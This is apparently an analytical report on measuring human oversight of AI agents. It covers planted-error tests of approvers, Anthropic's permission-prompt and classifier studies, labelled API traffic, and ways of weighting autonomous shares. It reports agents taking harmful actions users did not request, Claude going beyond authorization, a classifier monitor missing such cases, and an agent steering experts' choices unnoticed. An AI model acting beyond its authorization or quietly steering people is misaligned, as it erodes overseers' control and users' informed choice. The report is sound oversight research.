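5. Record the answer, the time taken and how many approvals the clerk had already given that day. Keep the same data for correct invoices.
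6. Compare the catch rate with the refusal rate for correct invoices. The random reviewer in the table would refuse 7% of both, so a 7% catch rate from that reviewer is no evidence of reading.
7. Tell the clerk afterward which invoices were planted and what was wrong with them.

When automated checks run before the clerk's review, testers have to put some errors straight into the clerk's queue to decide whether the clerk's approval counts. Suppose the checks stop 90% of planted errors and the clerk catches 40% of the rest. Only 6% get through, but the clerk makes just 4 of the 94 catches in every 100 errors. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of errors that gets past monitors and people together, as part of a wider reporting scheme for AI companies. That is the right figure for safety, but it doesn't show how much the clerk's review contributes.

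### How many errors to plant

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If a clerk's true miss rate is *m*, and the planted errors are equally hard and independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A clerk who catches 60 out of 60 could still miss about 5% of real errors. Bringing that down to 1% takes about 300 planted errors. For very small tests, the approximation is slightly too high. After 10 out of 10, it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

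If a clerk misses some, the miss rate needs an ordinary confidence interval. A clerk who misses 3 of 60 has an observed miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

It also matters whether the result is meant to describe a person or a team. Sixty planted errors spread evenly over six clerks give a fair estimate for the team but only ten trials per clerk. If five clerks catch every error and one catches none, the team's catch rate is 83%, which is not the rate of any individual clerk.

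Planting enough errors is hard in a small office. A clerk who handles 1,000 invoices a month could be given ten planted errors a month without much disruption, so 60 would take half a year. Planting all 60 in one week would be quicker, but finding errors so often would give the clerk a reason to check more carefully than usual.

Expecting a test has a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. An employer can reduce the problem by announcing that planted errors exist, then running the program for longer than anyone can stay on guard. Telling staff nothing might give a more accurate measurement, but a clerk who discovers a secret test will reasonably wonder what it was for. Hsu and colleagues say such testing requires labor protections and safeguards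 against using the results to punish people. They leave open whether it predicts how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations.

### What happened when Anthropic planted a dangerous command

The largest published test of people approving an agent's actions is in Anthropic's August post. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

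Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The post doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, but if they did so at the 3% rate of ordinary users, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. The decline is the most direct evidence so far that people get used to approving agents' actions, though some of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Each tester faced one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to get that far.

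Auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews the actions instead, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it let through. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the testers scoring low. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment where a deleted database would have done them no harm, and a developer protecting real work might have read more closely. Even if the true rate were several times higher than 13.6%, most dangerous commands would still go through.

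Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less controlled, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared and excludes the actions these users stopped reviewing.

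This evidence doesn't show that careful human review is worse than a classifier. In its March post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and called switching to it "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

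There seem to be no comparable results for the people who oversee agents inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues found that outside testers had planted failures to test the companies' AI monitors, but that nobody had published such a test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

### When there is no error to catch

Planted errors test whether people notice something wrong. They can't show who is making the choice when several answers are acceptable, as is often the case in professional work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin investigated this in a trial, described in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) a data analysis to do with Claude Code, which took about an hour according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory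 program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand or end the program.

Along the way, the participants had to make four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

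The 86% agreement rate somewhat overstates the agent's influence, because people would agree with it 50% of the time by chance. If the agent's preference settled a share *s* of the decisions and had no effect on the rest, where people would match it half the time, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* is 72%. This matches the trial's estimate that the agent's preference moved the choice by 72 percentage points. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favored the other one.

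The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's assigned preference for that decision moved it by 17 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agent may have shaped the outcome mostly through those earlier decisions, but a trial would have to be designed to test that. Cornelißen also notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

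When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking approvers whether they exercised judgment is therefore close to useless as a test. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents, in which manipulated listing prices swayed real estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. Unlike the students, who admitted the influence, the professionals mostly denied it.

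Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people would detect only large differences. In a study of 50 mammography readers that The Transmitter also describes, the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

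Both options were defensible every time, so the 86% does not measure how often experts accept bad advice. Going along with the agent saved effort without reducing accuracy. The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial does show that a person can approve every step of an analysis, remember the decisions accurately and still leave most of them to the agent.

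A company can use the same design. Suppose its policy allows a shared software license to be charged to either the sales or the support budget. The company could have the agent suggest one at random and measure how often the clerk chooses the suggested budget. If the clerk nearly always does, the clerk's approval still counts as consent to the payment, but anyone counting decisions should attribute the choice of budget to the agent.

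### Downgrading an approval that fails

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by how its approvals work in practice. An agent at tier T2 needs a person to approve every material action, while one at T3 handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the logs of a supposed T2 agent show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings require. The same principle works for individual approvals, but their draft gives no numerical thresholds, and they say that the link between signs in the logs and tiers still needs to be validated in the field.

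Until someone does that work, each organization has to choose a minimum catch rate before it runs the test, and publish it with the result. The minimum should depend on the damage an error could do. Suppose a company chooses 80% for payments. A clerk who catches 57 of 60 planted errors passes, because the low end of the confidence interval is about 86%. A clerk who catches 24 of 60 fails, because the high end is only about 53%. A clerk who catches 10 of 10 has not passed yet, because the true rate could be as low as 74%. That clerk's approvals stay "unproven", like approvals that nobody has tested.

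A clerk who passes the test may still lack the power to refuse or may see the invoice too late, so passing doesn't by itself make an approval meaningful. If the clerk fails, the approval should no longer count as meaningful. The record should keep the original code, such as ACTION, because a person did say yes and may have to answer for it, but a separate field should show that the review failed the test. If a sound standing rule also covered the payment, the payment belongs on the line for such rules. Otherwise it counts as autonomous, even if a classifier cleared it.

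Only the kinds of approval that fail the test should stop counting as human approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments in a month, 400 under a standing rule and 600 after a clerk's approval. If every click by the clerk counts as human approval and the standing rule doesn't, the autonomous share is 40%. Tests then show that the clerk catches planted errors in invoices above $1,000 but misses most of them in smaller invoices, which account for 450 of the approvals. Those 450 payments now count as autonomous, and the share rises to 85%. The other 150 still count as approved by a human.

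Some approvals should still count as review even when their group fails the test. If a clerk corrected the bank account on an invoice before approving it, the log contains direct evidence that the clerk used judgment about that account, even if the clerk approved other invoices in the queue reflexively.

If the clerk fails a test, approvals given after it count as failed until the clerk passes a new one. Approvals given between the clerk's last passed test and the failed one should revert to "unproven", because nobody knows when the clerk stopped reviewing. The clerk also needs a new test whenever the agent's model, the approval screen or the number of invoices changes substantially. If the clerk failed because 300 invoices arrive every morning, reducing the queue will probably help more than reminding the clerk to concentrate.

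## Collecting and labelling the records

A company that runs its own agents can build its approval log around the codes and tests above, but anyone measuring a whole product or industry must use records that other people kept for other purposes. The four main sources differ in which units and authorizations they show.

| Source | Units it shows | Authorizations it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
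| Product logs | Tool calls, turns and sessions | Permission prompts, approval settings and interruptions | Work outside the product, and what the person read |
| Provider traffic, labeled by a model | Single tool calls, with the text that led to them | Instructions, rules and approvals that appear in that text | Clicks in the customer's own software, and later review |
| The agent's code | The system as built, not the work it did | Approval steps and standing rules that the developer built in | How often anyone used them |
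| Surveys and interviews | Whole systems, sometimes tasks or workflows | Any kind, including a manager's phone call | Exact counts |

### Product logs

Of these sources, only product logs can record the approval click itself. The company that makes the product can learn the most from them. Anthropic, for example, can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish.

Outside analysts usually have less data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage data from Claude Code with records of the code that programmers submitted. It measures supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a person was active, where a turn is a stretch of agent activity between human inputs. Supervision was low (30% or less) in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for length, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of that rise could result from how supervision is measured. Someone who types for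 one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn but only 1% of a 100-minute turn, so measured supervision falls as turns get longer even if people don't change their behaviour.

Jellyfish also can't distinguish between a person interrupting the agent and one adding a helpful detail, and the durations it reports include waiting time. One agent in the longest group ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

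### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study used both product logs and provider traffic. The traffic came from its public API, the service through which customers' own software uses its models. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude label each one after reading its context, including the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. According to those labels:

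- 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests the share was lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more independence.

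The post's main text gives 73% for human involvement and 80% for safeguards, but neither figure is an approval rate. The post describes involvement only as a human "in the loop in some way" and leaves the precise definition to a separate appendix. A person who typed the request could count as involved even if the agent then acted without asking anyone, so subtracting 73% from 100% doesn't give an autonomous share of 27%. Similarly, an agent with restricted permissions has a safeguard even if nobody approves anything it does. One of the post's notes adds to the confusion by describing the 80% as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight.

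Claude also rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. The ratings don't measure whether a person approved the call. Automated checks of a system's health averaged 8.0, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

### Why calls, sessions and turns tell different stories

The Claude Code half of the study covers only one product, but it includes complete sessions. Its results look very different from those for individual calls.

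| Unit | Whose use | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | API customers | Signs of a human in the call's context | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Session | Claude Code users | Full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 |
| Turn | Claude Code users | Interruptions by the user | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, around 9% for experienced users |

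The session figures suggest that people hand over control as they gain experience, while the turn figures suggest that they interrupt more often. Both can be true because the session figures record a setting and the turn figures record what users did while the agent was working. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand.

Suppose an experienced user runs 100 sessions, each with four turns of ten actions. The user enables automatic approval in 40 sessions and interrupts 36 of the 400 turns. This means 40% of sessions ran without approval requests, and the user intervened in 9% of turns. A model labeling the 4,000 actions might label every one as involving a human, because a person typed all the prompts.

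The rise in interruptions also depends on the unit, since interruptions could be rising per turn but falling per action. In Anthropic's June study, Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. If new users interrupt 5% of five-action turns, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9% of 12-action turns, they interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because the June study rated expertise rather than counting sessions.

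Users interrupt Claude for various reasons, not only to correct errors. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, while in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Recording every stop as an approval request would greatly overstate how often people approved anything.

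Turn length is an even less direct measure. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Neither the rise nor the fall shows how many actions a person approved.

### Correcting the 73%

Anthropic checked some labels by hand. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The context often contains a person's words even when that person isn't directing the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message.

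Because the errors run mostly in one direction, the 73% is an upper bound on the involvement that the traffic can show. Let *p* be the true share of calls with a human involved, and *f* the share of calls without one that Claude wrongly labels "human involved". If Claude never misses a real person, then

0.73 = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*),

which gives

*p* = (0.73 − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

| False "human involved" rate (*f*) | Corrected share (*p*) |
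|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 61% |

These values of *f* are illustrative, since the post doesn't give a rate. If Claude also missed some real people, the correction would be smaller. The denominator would become *s* − *f*, where *s* is the share of calls with a human that Claude labels correctly. With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.2, the corrected share would be 71% instead of 66%.

In this formula, *f* is the share of calls without a human that are labeled "human involved". It is easy to confuse this with the share of "human involved" labels that are wrong. If someone checks 100 calls with that label and finds 10 labeled wrongly, the error rate among the labels is 10%. The true share of calls with a human is then 0.73 × 0.9, or 66%, and *f* is about 21%.

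Labeling errors could also distort the comparison between simple and complex tasks. If *f* were 0.2 for both, the corrected shares would be 84% and 59%, which is a wider gap than the published one. But *f* is probably higher for simple tasks, because moderating a message is a simple task and every call includes a person's words. For errors to explain the whole gap, Claude would have to mislabel at least 61% of the calls on the simplest tasks where no human was involved. That seems unlikely, so some of the gap is probably real.

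Labelling errors can distort estimates more when a label is rare. If Claude wrongly called 0.4% of reversible actions irreversible, about half of the 0.8% of actions labelled irreversible would be mistakes. If it instead recognized only half of the irreversible actions and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6%. Even an accurate share would not measure severity, because it would count a mistaken email the same as a ruinous one.

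The large sample doesn't solve any of these problems. With 998,481 independent calls, the sampling error on 73% would be about 0.1 percentage points, far smaller than any of the corrections in the table.

Sampling by call creates a separate problem because it gives more weight to long runs. Suppose people take part in nine runs of 10 calls each, while a tenth run has 210 calls and no human involvement. People are then involved in 90% of the runs but only 30% of the calls. If longer runs generally have less human involvement, as the results by complexity suggest, the share of runs with a person involved could be higher than the share of calls.

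Anthropic can't observe some human review. A customer's software may hold Claude's draft until an employee approves it, and the context of the call may not show that step. The 73% is therefore not an upper bound on all human review. Anthropic also couldn't separate real work from tests. Several of its riskiest groups of calls appear to be security evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through.

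### Inspecting the agent's code

Inspecting an agent's code can show whether it has to ask for approval, without anyone running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers scored each application on two attributes of impact (its possible actions and its environment) and three of oversight. Each attribute has three levels of autonomy.

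| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
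| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The overall kappa was 0.64. The raters agreed least about which actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

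The key AutoGen setting for human involvement determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. This setting can mislead an inspector, because an agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. That counts here as silence, not per-action approval. Applications with several agents are even harder to label. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRAG as having one agent that requires a human and others that run without one. Their scoring guide has a middle level for mixed settings, but their final scores place Dream Team at the highest autonomy level for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lowest.

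They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer depends on which actions come before the approval and how many there are, which can't be determined from code alone. A finding that seven of ten applications are at the highest level therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the applications' actions went unapproved.

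The method is still useful for finding standing rules and risky settings before an agent does damage. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently overrode them to run code outside a protected environment. A company could check in the same way whether its invoice agent can reach the payment tool without going through the clerk's approval screen.

Some companies now sell automated checks of this kind. LatticeFlow AI's *Human approval for high risk actions* scores an agent 1 if every enabled tool outside a whitelist requires human approval, and 0 otherwise. An agent whose payment tool is on the whitelist could therefore score 1 while paying every invoice without approval, so any report of the score has to include the whitelist.

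Inspectors also need access to the code. For closed products, they often have only the developer's documentation, and the AI Agent Index found that developers share far more about features than about safety practices. For 25 of the 30 agents it covered, developers disclosed no internal safety results.

### Asking the people who build agents

Surveys can cover systems whose logs and code are private. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses that described systems in full or pilot use. Sixty people answered the question about how many steps an agent takes before a human intervenes. According to their answers, 68% of the agents take at most ten steps, and 47% take fewer than five.

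Pan and colleagues recruited through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, so those 60 weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the true value of the 68% could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so it describes agents built on older models. Pan and colleagues present their findings as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

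The unit here is the system, so an agent with a few hundred users counts as much as one with a million. The number of steps before an intervention also doesn't determine the share of steps a person approved. If an agent stops at every tenth step and a person approves only that step, 90% of the steps are autonomous. If the person instead approves all ten steps before any of them takes effect, none are autonomous.

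The interviews are more informative about why agents stop so soon. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built agents that follow a predefined workflow, and only one team let its agent explore without constraints, in an isolated test environment. Some agents only recommend actions, which engineers then carry out. The log of such an agent might contain many steps that only read data.

Pan and colleagues' survey also reports that 74% of respondents rely on humans to evaluate their agents. This is close to Anthropic's 73%, but that figure measures human involvement in tool calls, while the survey's comes from 31 answers about how teams check whether outputs are correct, including during development. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Because the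 three figures measure different things, their similarity appears to be a coincidence.

### Validating labels by hand

The Stanford study was part of a pilot in which three outside groups each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The answers were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company withheld all results from one question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

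Labelling questions often mistakenly force an answer. If Claude is required to judge every conversation, it will do so even when the text contains almost no evidence, so Anthropic recommends an explicit "n/a" option. For approvals, replacing "Was a human involved?" with three narrower questions also helps: did a person start this run, did a person choose this action, and did a person approve it before it took effect? Each question needs a "can't tell" option, and reports should publish how often the labeller used it.

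Two people should check the model's labels by independently labelling a random sample of calls, without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include calls the model labelled "human involved" and calls it didn't, because checking only the first group can't reveal people the model missed. Taking one call per run prevents a single long run from filling the sample.

Agreement between the two readers has to be judged against chance. Suppose each finds a human involved in 73% of calls and they agree on 85%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

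κ = (0.85 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.62.

A low kappa usually means the definition needs work. The readers should settle their disagreements, rewrite the question if necessary, and then measure the error rate on a fresh sample. A question tuned to one set of calls will have a lower error rate on that set than on others.

Suppose they finally check 200 calls that the model labeled "human involved" and 100 that it labeled "no human". They find 30 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. If the model found a human in 73% of all calls, the corrected share is

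0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × 0.02 ≈ 63%,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 66%. Labeling another million calls would hardly narrow that range, but checking more of them by hand would.

Neither human readers nor the model can see an approval that isn't in the transcript, so part of the sample should be checked against the harness's approval log or with the customer. Where privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the calls, as they did in Anthropic's February study, testers can stage runs in which they know who approved each action. The error rate from these runs may not hold for customers' traffic, so the report should state which runs it came from.

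## Calculating the share: one log, many headlines

Suppose an invoice agent's log records 30,000 actions in a month across 1,000 invoices, each of which is one task. The company authorizes the work in four ways, depending on the type of invoice.

| Group | Tasks | Actions per task | Total actions | Value per task | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 5 | 3,000 | €1,000 | A clerk approves every action |
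| B | 300 | 20 | 6,000 | €2,000 | A clerk signs off each task |
| C | 90 | 100 | 9,000 | €5,000 | A manager approves three batches of 30 tasks |
| D | 10 | 1,200 | 12,000 | €35,000 | A standing rule covers them |

The D invoices might be long freight bills, for which the agent has to match hundreds of deliveries to orders. We assume for now that every approval came before the effects it covers, and that each approver had read what they were approving.

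### Four counting rules

The next table gives the autonomous share under four counting rules. Each rule accepts the same forms of authorization as the one above it, plus one more.

| What counts as approval | Autonomous share of actions | Autonomous share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval only | (6,000 + 9,000 + 12,000) / 30,000 = 90% | (300 + 90 + 10) / 1,000 = 40% |
| Task sign-off too | (9,000 + 12,000) / 30,000 = 70% | (90 + 10) / 1,000 = 10% |
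| Batch approval too | 12,000 / 30,000 = 40% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Standing rules too | 0 / 30,000 = 0% | 0 / 1,000 = 0% |

The company could truthfully report that 90% of its agent's actions were autonomous, or that people had approved 99% of its invoices.

The two columns differ because the tasks differ in length. Group D contains 1% of the tasks but 40% of the actions. The share of actions is higher in every row but the last because this company approves its longest tasks least closely. That is probably common but not inevitable. If the company put the A invoices under the standing rule and had the clerk approve every action on the D invoices, 60% of actions and 99% of tasks would be autonomous when only per-action approval counts.

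The results also depend on the assumed timing. If 4 of the 20 actions in each B task took effect before the clerk signed off, another 1,200 actions were autonomous. If task sign-off is accepted, the share of actions then rises from 70% to 74%, while the share of tasks stays at 10%.

In a measure of how much AI does on its own, only approvals of the particular case should count, which rules out the bottom row. Whether the batch approvals count depends on which invoices the manager opened. Suppose the manager opened 15 of the 90 C invoices and approved the rest unseen. If only the opened invoices count as approved, the autonomous share is 65% of actions, or (7,500 + 12,000) / 30,000, and 8.5% of tasks, or (75 + 10) / 1,000.

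### Grouping the tasks into workflows

Suppose the 1,000 tasks belong to 50 workflows of 20 tasks each, and the ten D tasks are in ten different workflows. If batch approval is accepted, 10 of the 50 workflows (20%) contain an autonomous task, and none consists only of autonomous tasks. The average proportion of autonomous tasks per workflow is 1%, the same as the share of all tasks, because the workflows are all the same size. If the ten D tasks were all in one workflow, only 2% of workflows would contain an autonomous task.

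Knowing where the D tasks are isn't enough to calculate the workflow share under every rule. If only per-action approval counts, 400 tasks are autonomous. They could fill 20 workflows completely or be spread across all 50, with eight in each, so the share of workflows containing an autonomous task could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The company can calculate the exact share only if its records link each task to a workflow.

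### Counting money instead

The invoices are worth €2 million in all: €600,000 in group A, €600,000 in B, €450,000 in C and €350,000 in D. The autonomous share of the money is:

- (600,000 + 450,000 + 350,000) / 2,000,000 = 70% if only per-action approval counts;
- (450,000 + 350,000) / 2,000,000 = 40% if task sign-off counts too;
- 350,000 / 2,000,000 = 17.5% if batch approval counts too; and
- zero if standing rules count as well.

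Three different calculations would support the headline that AI does 40% of the company's invoice work by itself. The figure is the share of tasks if only per-action approval counts, the share of money if task sign-off also counts, and the share of actions if batch approval counts as well. Two companies that both report 40% may therefore use AI very differently.

European payment statistics show a similar gap between number and value. Banks in the EU often require strong customer authentication, in which payers prove their identity in two ways, such as with a card and a PIN. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, payers did this for about 64% of card payments by value in 2024 but only 40% by number. Most of the difference comes from contactless payments in shops, which are often exempt. For bank transfers, the two figures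 were much closer, at 77% and 71%. These figures don't measure autonomy, because a person who taps a card without entering a PIN is still making the payment, but they show how much a share by number can differ from a share by value when small payments are exempt.

The choice can also change a ranking. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects and counted how many results were at least as good as a professional's. Grok 4 succeeded on more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% compared with 1.7%), but GPT-5's successes were worth more ($1,180 compared with $858, out of a possible $143,991). The agents in that test are long out of date, and each had so few successes that one expensive project could reverse the order. The test also measured what agents could do rather than what anyone had approved, but rankings can change in the same way in approval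 data when a few large payments make up much of the total.

Money is a convenient weight because the company already records it, but it gives no weight to actions that move no money, such as an agent emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The same money can also be counted twice. If one task orders €5,000 of goods and another pays for them, the two tasks add up to €10,000.

### Weighting by reversibility

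Irreversible mistakes deserve more weight than reversible ones. Zheng and colleagues apply this principle to authorization in their framework for scientific work by people and AI, where an organization may delegate routine, reversible actions broadly but may need stronger authorization for those that are hard to reverse. For measurement, each action gets a weight, and the autonomous share is the total weight of the autonomous actions divided by the total weight of all actions.

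Suppose each of the 1,000 tasks ends with one irreversible payment, and the other 29,000 actions are reads or edits that are easy to correct. If a payment has a weight of 10 and every other action a weight of 1, the total weight is 29,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 39,000. Each D task has 1,199 other actions and one payment, for a weight of 1,209, so the ten D tasks total 12,090. With batch approval accepted, the weighted autonomous share is 12,090 / 39,000, or 31%, compared with 40% when all actions count equally.

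| Weight of a payment | Only per-action approval counts | Task sign-off counts too | Batch approval counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 78% | 56% | 31% |
| 100 | 52% | 24% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 12% | 2% |
| Only payments count | 40% | 10% | 1% |

As the weight rises, the share moves from the figure for actions to the figure for tasks, because each task has exactly one payment. Whoever chooses the weight can therefore get any figure between 40% and 1% in the last column without changing the records.

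### Weighting by harm

Harm is closer to what most people worry about, but it is harder to estimate than reversibility. One way to estimate it is to multiply the value of each payment by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the company's records show that 2% of the money in groups A, B and C went to the wrong place, compared with 0.2% in group D. The expected losses are then €12,000, €12,000, €9,000 and €700. If batch approval is accepted, the autonomous share of expected harm is 700 / 33,700, or about 2%.

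That 2% is correct only if the company found the errors in group D, where nobody reviewed the individual payments. If the true error rate there were 2%, as in the other groups, the share would be 17.5%. If it were 5%, the share would be 35%. Error records are least reliable for the actions that a measure of autonomy is meant to count, so the company should audit a random sample of D payments before using their error rate as a weight.

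A rule restricted to known suppliers isn't necessarily safe either. The EBA and ECB found that transfers exempt from authentication because the payee was on the customer's trusted list had a higher fraud rate by value than transfers in general, although both rates were very low. But authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones overall, probably because banks require authentication for riskier payments. So a difference in error rates between approved and unapproved payments can come from which payments the company chose to have approved, rather than from the approval itself.

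Estimates of harm also help to decide what the autonomous share ought to be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of the cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without human review:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β describes how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest share is

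*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*),

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5, the formula gives 78% when the expected harm is 30% of the review cost, and 33% when it is half. Once the harm is as large as the review cost, the company should review everything.

The model treats all actions alike, so it works better if the company applies it to each type of action separately. Suppose a review costs €2, an unreviewed payment has an expected harm of €20, and any other unreviewed action has an expected harm of one cent. The company should then review all 1,000 payments and none of the other 29,000 actions. Its autonomous share would be 97% by action, which sounds reckless even though a person would have approved every payment.

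### Who sets the weights

The team that runs the agent knows the work best but may want a low figure. Under *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risk of companies' AI agents, the head of the business line scores the greatest harm a wrong output could do, on a scale of 1 to 10. The chief risk officer or a delegate then countersigns the score.

That is a sensible division of responsibility, but the scale would distort a measure of autonomy. Its example of a 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so part of the score depends on whether a person approves the action. Suppose two payments are identical except that a clerk confirms one, and the company scores the confirmed payment 5 and the other 10. The weighted autonomous share is 10 / 15, or 67%, when it should be 50%. Weights should reflect the harm an action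 could do, regardless of who approved it.

Scores from 1 to 10 also make poor weights because the intervals between them have no fixed size. Anthropic treated Claude's 1-to-10 risk ratings of tool calls as comparative, not precise. An action scored 8 is riskier than one scored 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as risky. If a mistaken payment costs 1,000 times as much as a mistaken read, scoring them 10 and 1 gives an autonomous share of 31% instead of 2% in the last column of the weights table.

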